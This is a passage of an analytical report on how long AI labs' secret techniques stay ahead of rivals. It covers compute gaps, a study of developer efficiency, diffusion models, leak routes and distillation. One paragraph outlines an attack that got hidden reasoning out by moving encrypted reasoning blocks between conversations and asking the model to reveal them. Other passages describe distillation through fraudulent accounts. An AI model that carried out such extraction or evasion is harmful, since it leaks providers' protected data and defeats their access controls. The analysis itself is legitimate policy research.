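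Estimates of the gap between the two countries as a whole depend on the measure used. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Chinese models about six and a half months behind. The gap in capital spending is smaller, at about seven times. Mint cites about $400 billion for the largest, mostly American, data-centre companies in 2025 and $57 billion for China's internet leaders.

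Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. That is twice the actual lead, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds about 3.3 months (16 is four doublings), and a tenfold advantage adds about 11. On these figures, compute is more than enough to explain the whole Chinese lag without any effect from secrecy. But a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much one lab can use for one model, so the match between the figures could be a coincidence.

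Events in late 2026 give some further support for the importance of chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had delayed releases after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but attributes this partly to new defences against distillation. Because both changes happened at once, it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

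### Do some labs have a "secret sauce"?

Hidden methods should show up as better results from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \tau_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

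Here *y* is model *i*'s score on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult multiple-choice exam, corrected for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, *c* is the model's training compute, *τ* is the progress that all developers shared by period *t*, *ν* is the advantage of developer *j*, and *ε* is the remainder for that model. The researchers estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

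They found that *β* for compute was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model with a score of 50% would rise to about 69%. The same coefficient converts a developer's advantage into an equivalent amount of compute:

$$M_j = 10^{\nu_j / \beta_c}$$

For DeepSeek, *ν* is 0.282, which gives a factor of 2.3. The small developers that serve as the baseline would have needed 2.3 times as much compute to match DeepSeek's results.

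| Developer | Advantage (*ν*) | Equivalent compute factor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrecy matters most here, have middling estimated advantages that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for 01.AI, a Chinese startup that released model weights, is higher than either. The estimates measure efficiency from any source, including better data, careful tuning and larger models used as teachers. A developer could publish its entire method and still have a large advantage, so *ν* doesn't measure the value of secrecy.

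Mertens and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered using a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit among overlapping factors. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so it gets the average, 35. The developer's identity adds 20 if counted first and 10 if counted second, so it gets 15.

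In the actual data, compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers. The developer's identity explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. Much of the rest was specific to individual models. Within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. A company's average advantage therefore obscures large differences between its models, some of which may come from techniques it used in only some of them.

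At the frontier, compute appeared to matter far more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which lowered the total by 1.3.

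This result depends on compute figures that may be badly wrong. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate and is nearly 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeat the analysis without such estimates, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best model in the last period. Compute is still the largest factor in that analysis, contributing 1.5 to the rise in log-odds.

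But their figure for V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes V3's training. This is probably because their formula counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, although each token uses only some of them. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same coefficient, compute would contribute only about 0.55, less than shared progress, and DeepSeek would look considerably more efficient than it does in the table.

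The study also leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because its data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. With the ten excluded models added, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Differences between developers mattered somewhat more on a mathematics benchmark than on MMLU-Pro. Both findings suggest that technique matters more in reasoning and mathematics, where OpenAI's withheld methods produced some of its biggest gains.

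Technique matters more clearly below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a corrected score of 15% fell about 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own advantages contributing about equally. A lab's private methods may therefore do more to reduce the compute it needs for a given score than to keep it ahead, and a lag based on the best available scores would not reflect that benefit.

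### Time before the first demonstration

The lags are measured from public dates, so they exclude any time the originator had a technique working in private. If labs wait longer to show techniques they intend to withhold, the measured lags understate how long secrecy kept those labs ahead.

There is little evidence that other differences between the cases affect the lags. The known delays are an estimated four months for the GPT-3 paper and six weeks for Mythos Preview. We can't tell from them how long either method had been working, and two cases are too few to show a pattern.

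Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before the announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model about five months after the announcement, so if the rumour is true, most of its public lag came after it had worked out the method. That would fit Hendrycks' view that American labs had o1-level models before they released them.

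ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers the effect of American labs holding finished models back for longer. In its example, a further six-month delay would also deprive Chinese labs of about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably hold steady or even widen. Lags counted from public releases would not include the extra lead.

Rumours like those about OpenAI's reasoning project also bias the comparison, because they let other labs begin work before the first demonstration and so shorten the public lag. Such early starts are more likely when the originator keeps a technique private for a long time.

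### Motive and data

A lag can also be long because nobody was trying very hard, as with mixture-of-experts. Without that case, the average strict lag for published advances falls from 19.9 months to 15.3, and the difference between the groups falls from about ten months to under six.

Excluding the case could remove some of the effect under study, however. A product demonstrates its value better than a paper does, so the motive to follow an advance depends partly on how it becomes public.

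Chinese labs may also have had goals other than reaching the frontier. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world than on a race to the frontier. He attributed this partly to limited access to compute and capital, and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the withheld lags for o3 and GPT-5 are long partly because Chinese labs chose to build cheaper models.

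Access to data could have biased the lags in either direction. Huawei's team had to assemble a new collection of Chinese text before it could follow GPT-3, which lengthened the lag for a published technique. Kuaishou and ByteDance run huge video platforms, which might have helped them match Sora and Sora 2. But Vidu, the first Chinese follower of Sora, came from a startup and a university, so a first imitation did not require owning a video platform. Owning one may have mattered more for quality.

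### Separating a follower's own research from diffusion

Most of these confounds change how fast a follower can progress by itself, while secrecy is supposed to change how much it learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on agreements to pause AI development, puts the two sources of progress in separate terms. A follower's capability, *F_B*, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \underbrace{a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}}_{\text{own research}} + \underbrace{\delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

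In the first term, *a* is the follower's initial research speed, *γ* is the growth of its research capacity as it adds compute, and *φ* represents the help that AI models give to research. In the second term, *F* is the leader's capability and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Stronger labs have a higher *a*, faster growth in their chip supply raises *γ*, and effective secrecy lowers *δ*.

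If the leader stops, and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, a gap of size *G* takes this long to close:

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month and *δ* is 13.3%. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so 31 points remain after six months and closing the whole gap takes 12 months.

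Gan chose values of *a* and *δ* that reproduce two targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating *δ* from data on past techniques. In that scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the full model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share that Gan calls "model-implied rather than directly measured". In the simpler version with constant research speed, that share falls from 94% to 58% as the follower's starting lag increases from four months to eight.

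With these assumptions, halving diffusion (*δ*) lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. If secrecy adds only about three months in practice, a comparison of eight cases whose lags range from four to 29 months is unlikely to detect that effect.

The fitted values may also overstate diffusion's contribution. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which implies 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the follower had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the ratio 80,000 Hours gives for the two countries, its research would run at 25% of the leader's pace. The closest variant Gan reports uses 27%. In that variant, diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress and the catch-up time is 9.1 months.

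In another variant, diffusion contributes nothing. The follower still starts six months behind and advances at the same initial speed, but entirely through its own research. It would catch up in six months if the leader stopped. At the start, an outside observer could not tell this follower from one that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. A typical lag of six or seven months is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for *δ*, including zero.

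## How does knowledge of a withheld technique reach other labs?

Gan's *δ* is a single number for everything a follower learns from the leader. Other labs can learn from a public demonstration, work backwards from earlier papers, hire the originator's staff, pick up gossip and press leaks, steal files, or train on the outputs of the originator's model. Only some of these routes reveal the method, but each one shortens the lag for a withheld technique, so the lags measured here understate how long complete secrecy would delay followers.

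### What a demonstration gives away

In the RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a subtle training trick may be almost invisible from outside a company, whereas outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of a reasoning model.

The history of o1 gives a rough idea of how much the demonstration itself helped other labs. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders trace o1 back to an OpenAI project called Q*, which existed by November 2023. By their count, OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. No other lab released a comparable model in that time, but DeepSeek released one 69 days after the announcement, and Google did so after 98 days.

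The contrast probably exaggerates the effect, because Q* may have been far weaker than o1 and other labs' base models were improving in the meantime. Q* was also not entirely secret. The press reported on it that November, though rivals learned little beyond its name and a claim that it could solve school mathematics problems. Still, the timing suggests that labs delay their rivals more by hiding a result than by hiding the method behind it.

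Knowing that a result is possible doesn't guarantee that another lab can fully match it. The academic team that tried to rebuild AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published its method scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with DeepMind's 90%, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. DeepMind then published the method, so nobody knows how long the team would have taken to close the gap.

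Published advances come with demonstrations too, so this route doesn't bias the comparison between published and withheld cases. But it means none of the cases shows what happens when a lab reveals nothing at all.

### Working backwards from papers

Labs that wanted to match o1 could find several plausible methods in years of published work on reasoning. A group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University dates its attempt from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI announced o1. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's first approach. A program searched a tree of possible solution steps, including wrong ones. The researchers joined selected branches into long attempts that ended in the right answer, had a language model add moments of doubt and correction, and trained a model on the results.

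DeepSeek also tried tree search, but dropped it and succeeded with reinforcement learning. Earlier papers therefore give a lab guesses to start from, but the lab still has to run experiments to find out which one works.

This route shortens the lag most when a withheld technique is a short step beyond published work, as the techniques behind o1 and Sora were. The leading American labs have published less since late 2022, so this route may help less with future techniques unless other labs publish enough to make up for it.

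### Staff, gossip and press leaks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how an outsider might obtain an insight that a lab wanted to keep secret. They drew on 20 experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, ten of whom met in May 2025 while the others took part separately. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for each of five classes of attacker. The weakest was an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest was a state with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion for one operation.

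The study lists 44 methods, most of them from earlier RAND work on protecting model weights. Six are specific to insights, because people can pass on an insight without copying a file. These six include getting information from former employees, steering a conversation to draw out secrets, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

Some insights fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short verbal explanation. Workshop participants said that even one as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, is much harder to take out of a lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easily a lab could protect it.

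Participants consistently ranked human sources as the most serious threat, including staff who give something away by accident. They judged several methods feasible even for the weakest attackers:

- using exposed passwords or misconfigured systems
- tricking staff
- tampering with outside software that the lab relies on
- learning from former employees

These are judgements about what could happen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of any particular leak, so their study can't show by how many months leaks have shortened a lag.

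Staff who change employer probably bring the most knowledge, because they know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded. But hiring helps American labs catch up more than it helps Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI guesses that this partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore explain some of the extra time Chinese labs took to match o3 and GPT-5.

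Gossip also spreads most easily among people who know each other. Buck writes that he often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him what seem like leaks of important secrets. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them, but Buck doesn't say whether they had heard about the result or found it themselves.

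He has also estimated the value of inside knowledge by asking how far into the future he would have to see for it to be as useful as the information he would get from a job at a leading AI company. His median guess was 2.5 months, and company staff he asked gave a similar median. The estimate is one person's judgement about information that helps make AI safe, and he considers algorithmic secrets the least important part of that information. It also compares insiders with him, a well-connected outsider who already hears the rumours. A lab in Hangzhou presumably hears fewer, so the figure does not measure how long secrecy delays a Chinese competitor.

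Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt o1's technique within two weeks, but it offers no document or named witness. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how Anthropic did it. Anthropic could have worked from OpenAI's announcement, from gossip or from its own earlier research.

Press leaks reach Chinese labs as easily as American ones. Unconfirmed accounts of GPT-4's size and mixture-of-experts design circulated within months of its release, and any lab that believed them had fewer designs to test.

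### Theft

As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The leading Chinese labs have at least some of each, but there is little public evidence of such thefts. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files mainly concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not the recipe for a particular model.

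Nobody appears to have publicly linked any of the Chinese matches compared here to theft. That doesn't rule theft out, since successful espionage leaves little public evidence. This also makes it hard to check Aschenbrenner's June 2024 prediction that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China in the following 12 to 24 months.

### Copying a capability without learning the method

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on the answers of another lab's model. The new model can acquire much of the original's skill, but the follower doesn't find out what data, rewards or training steps produced that skill.

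Huang and colleagues found a far simpler method than their tree search. They collected tens of thousands of long solutions through OpenAI's API and trained one of Alibaba's mathematics models on them. By 25 November 2024, 74 days after o1-preview came out, they had reported that their model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, and the comparison omits the Alibaba model's score before this training, so it doesn't show how much the model gained from o1.

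In another experiment, they trained a general-purpose Alibaba model on 10,750 examples made from about 5,000 of o1's solutions and their translations. Its rating for open-ended answers rose from 77 to 87 on one set of questions, but its score on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, stayed at about 10%. The model had apparently learned some of o1's manner of answering without gaining factual knowledge.

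A lab that copies a capability without learning the method behind it can't apply that method to its next model, so it must return to the originator for the next advance. Benchmark scores don't show whether a lab has learned the method. Buck and Anders think developers probably used substantial distillation to train open-weight models, in which case the gap in scores understates how far behind the developers' algorithms are. The same could be true of the Chinese models that matched o3 and GPT-5.

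### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the labs got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

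The token estimates below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
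| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. By that measure, Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected enough to make a real difference, while DeepSeek collected a modest amount. But DeepSeek chose its requests well. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and in others, to grade answers against a list of criteria. A follower can use such grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning, so copying a capability is hard to separate from building one.

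MiniMax's alleged behaviour looks more like plain copying. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It would have had less need to switch if it had already learned to produce the same improvement.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the dispute because it competes with the labs and supports export controls.

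DeepSeek and MiniMax have apparently not publicly answered the February accusation. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the claim about K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. After US agencies issued a joint warning in September, the ministry called their allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique, as Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

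An older dispute matters more for the o1 comparison. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek later told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that DeepSeek acknowledged training R1's base model on web text, which includes AI-generated material.

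Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek's denial was true. But other labs had since tried DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested to him that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those results are better evidence than the denial, but they suggest only that DeepSeek didn't need to copy. DeepSeek has not published the training data that would show whether it copied.

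### What hiding the chain of thought prevents

A student model trained on a chain of thought can imitate the steps as well as the final answer. DeepSeek left R1's reasoning visible and trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of AIME 2024, not far below R1's 79.8%. Huang and colleagues, who had to work around OpenAI's restrictions on o1's reasoning, reached only 43% with a student more than twice as large. The restrictions may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek also had many more examples.

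Hiding a model's reasoning makes this form of copying harder, but it doesn't stop a lab from developing a reasoning model on its own, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Hidden reasoning can also leak. OpenAI's API sends the reasoning to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to exploit such a system in July 2026 without breaking the encryption. One method was to move a block from one conversation to another and ask the model there to write out the block's contents. Independent researchers tested a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using a weaker model from the same company to read a stronger model's reasoning, and it worked until they reported it.

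OpenAI linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. The busiest days were 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those requests came too late to affect K3's performance at launch.

### How much does distillation shorten the lag?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms and data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both views and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review shows that distillation is common in Chinese research and industry, but does not show how many months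 it saves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the American disclosures.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab approach the frontier with several times less compute. If each doubling of compute is worth about 3.3 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, needing three to five times less compute would shorten the lag by about five to eight months. That is large compared with lags of four to 15 months, but the compute saving and the value of a doubling are both rough guesses. Epoch AI also cites Lambert's argument that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a lab to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

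Distillation probably affected the published cases much less, because they date from 2020 and 2021, when Chinese labs had few strong models to copy from. Distillation therefore shortens the later lags for a reason unrelated to how well the original developer hid its method.

If distillation is the main reason for short lags, Chinese labs should fall further behind as defences against it improve. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. But the same article passes on an unverified report that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to distilling GPT-6 Astra. If they did, their lags could stay short even if distillation is the main reason for them.

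### What would complete secrecy be worth?

The follower in the earlier example, 100 points behind, needed 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped improving. By Gan's simpler equation, it would need about 29 months if it learned nothing from the leader and gained only its own 3.4 points a month. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, and complete secrecy would add less time if diffusion contributes less than the scenario assumes.

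Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls. It doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, so it gives no figure for secrecy alone.

Near-complete secrecy would also be a heavy burden on a lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that to resist a capable state, the lab would have to isolate and shield its offices, vet staff to government standards, restrict researchers' travel and communication, and divide knowledge among small groups so that few people understood the whole method. They expect these measures to slow development, which would reduce the lead the lab was trying to protect.

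## What happens when the same technique goes from withheld to published?

When someone publishes a technique that had been secret, many more groups can match it, but there is little evidence that the strongest labs do so faster. The clearest results come from patents, where earlier publication led other inventors to build on the work sooner. The two AI cases, reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, are harder to interpret.

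Studying one technique before and after publication avoids many of the problems of comparing GPT-3 with o1, because the technique is equally difficult in both periods and needs the same kinds of chips and data. The main remaining confound is time. By publication, followers have had longer to work on the problem and their base models have improved. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, report that some researchers had tried methods like R1's two years earlier with much worse results, presumably because their base models were weaker. Some labs would therefore have caught up after the publication date even if nobody had published the method.

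Another problem is that labs rarely publish a method by itself. DeepSeek and DeepMind both released weights along with their papers, so followers could copy or use the finished model instead of rebuilding it.

### Reasoning models before and after R1

DeepSeek published R1's method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI showed o1-preview. If matching o1-preview means solving at least 44.6% of AIME 2024 in one attempt, as o1-preview did, four companies matched it too early to have used R1's paper: DeepSeek and Alibaba in November 2024, Moonshot on the day the paper came out, and Google a day later. ByteDance is a fifth if we accept its claim that the reasoning mode of Doubao-1.5-pro, released on 22 January, beat o1 on AIME. The Chinese company iFlytek also released a reasoning model, Spark X1, on 15 January, but Mercer and colleagues give no comparable score for it.

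At least seven more companies matched o1-preview in the four months after publication. xAI and Anthropic did so in February, Tencent and Nvidia in March, and Microsoft, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI in April. Anthropic and xAI had probably started well before R1, since both released their models within five weeks of the paper. The other five had at least eight weeks. That was long enough to use DeepSeek's recipe, whose final training runs had taken less than 12 days, but the dates don't show how much each company relied on it. Even without publication, one might expect about the same rise, from five companies to seven or more, for a popular technique.

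Publication made a clearer difference to small groups. On 25 January, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported reproducing R1-Zero's approach on a small scale. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, using only 8,000 problems. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH. As in R1-Zero's training, the answers grew longer and the model began to check its own work.

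Five days is very little time to prepare data, train a model and write up the results, so the Hong Kong team probably had most of its software ready before R1 came out. It also used PPO, the older algorithm, instead of DeepSeek's GRPO. The team quickly confirmed that the idea worked, but its model remained well below o1-preview, so this doesn't count as a match.

### Did followers use the method or the model?

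The small groups that did pass o1-preview mostly trained on R1's answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of many such projects. Those in the table all trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on worked solutions, most or all of them written by R1. The last row shows DeepSeek's own student model for comparison.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
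|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 | Not reported |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | Not reported |

A thousand good training examples were enough to beat o1-preview on the 2024 exam. But some of these scores may be inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports described properly checking their training data for test questions, and Light-R1's developers found MATH-500 problems in several of the other datasets. The four projects with results on the 2025 exam scored 7 to 19 points lower than on the 2024 exam, though the newer exam may also have been harder.

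*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes the OpenThoughts model as matching or even surpassing DeepSeek's student model, but the OpenThoughts model scored 4.6 points lower on AIME 2024.

Small groups had been copying reasoning models before R1. The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had reached 43% with o1's solutions in November. On 10 January, a Berkeley group's Sky-T1 model also reached 43% after training on about 17,000 solutions from Alibaba's QwQ. Bespoke Labs then scored 63% using solutions from R1, with a very similar procedure, the same starting model and about as many examples. Most of the 20-point gain probably came from having a better model to copy. Neither group needed to know how DeepSeek had trained R1.

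Only the groups that used reinforcement learning without R1's answers show how much the published method helped, and they progressed more slowly. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* reviews such models, and the best one with seven billion parameters scored 43.3%, still just short of o1-preview. ByteDance researchers at first got only 30% with GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting point. ByteDance reached 50% in mid-March after making several changes to the algorithm.

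ByteDance's difficulty shows that the January paper left out some of the method. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek had not released the training data or the configurations for the main stages. By the end of January, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had started a project to rebuild the missing data and code in public.

ByteDance passed o1-preview this way about eight weeks after R1's paper. DeepSeek, with far less information about the method, had released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The two efforts are not equivalent, because ByteDance used a small open model and DeepSeek had begun its research before o1. Still, these timings give no sign that publication dramatically shortened the work for a well-equipped lab.

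### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020 at CASP14, a competition to predict protein shapes, and published the full method on 15 July 2021. RoseTTAFold, an academic team's attempt to match it, came out the same day. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a final component that treated a rotated protein as the same shape. The team did not know the exact architecture, the quantities DeepMind trained the network to minimise, or its training tricks.

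The scores of about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2 are averages of the TM-score, which compares a predicted shape with the true one:

$$\text{TM} = \max \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

Here *L* is the number of amino acids in the protein, *dᵢ* is the distance between amino acid *i*'s predicted and true positions, and *d₀* is a scale that grows with the protein's length. The maximum is over all ways of laying one shape on top of the other. For a protein of 150 amino acids, *d₀* is about 4.6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and an amino acid misplaced by that distance counts for half a point instead of a full one.

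Less compute may explain part of RoseTTAFold's shortfall. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the compute DeepMind used. Epoch AI still guesses that AlphaFold 2's design was more efficient. If so, the missing details also mattered.

DeepMind's release of the code and weights let anyone run AlphaFold 2, and a week later DeepMind opened a public database of about 350,000 predicted structures. Training an equally good model took other groups much longer. The released code could make predictions but not train a new network. In August 2022 DP Technology, a Beijing company, reported that its Uni-Fold, trained from scratch, matched AlphaFold 2. An academic group reported the same for OpenFold that November. These reports came 13 and 16 months after publication, compared with seven months for the academics who had worked without the paper.

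That doesn't mean publication slowed anyone down. RoseTTAFold only came close to matching DeepMind's model. Uni-Fold and OpenFold did match it, and they would probably have been much harder to build without the paper. But most researchers had no reason to train their own version once they could download DeepMind's. Releasing a model can therefore lengthen the measured lag while making the capability available immediately.

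AlphaFold 2 is in one respect a better test of technique than any language model, because its main training data was a public archive of known protein structures and a university could afford the compute.

### How fast do industrial secrets leak?

Economists have studied disclosure with far larger samples than AI provides. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) reported data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

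A year is longer than the six months Cottier thought another lab would need to rediscover GPT-3 or its scaling laws, and close to the 11-month median for withheld AI advances. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, not when they could make an equally good product. Information may also leak faster in AI, where researchers often change employers and customers can test a new model as soon as it is released. Still, his result suggests that few technical secrets lasted long in ordinary industry, well before AI labs began keeping their own.

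*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to compare two kinds of disclosure by the same companies, scientific papers and patents. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. This fits the idea that scientific publishing spreads knowledge faster. But a firm's papers and patents describe different work, so the study has the same weakness as a comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

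### Publishing patent applications earlier

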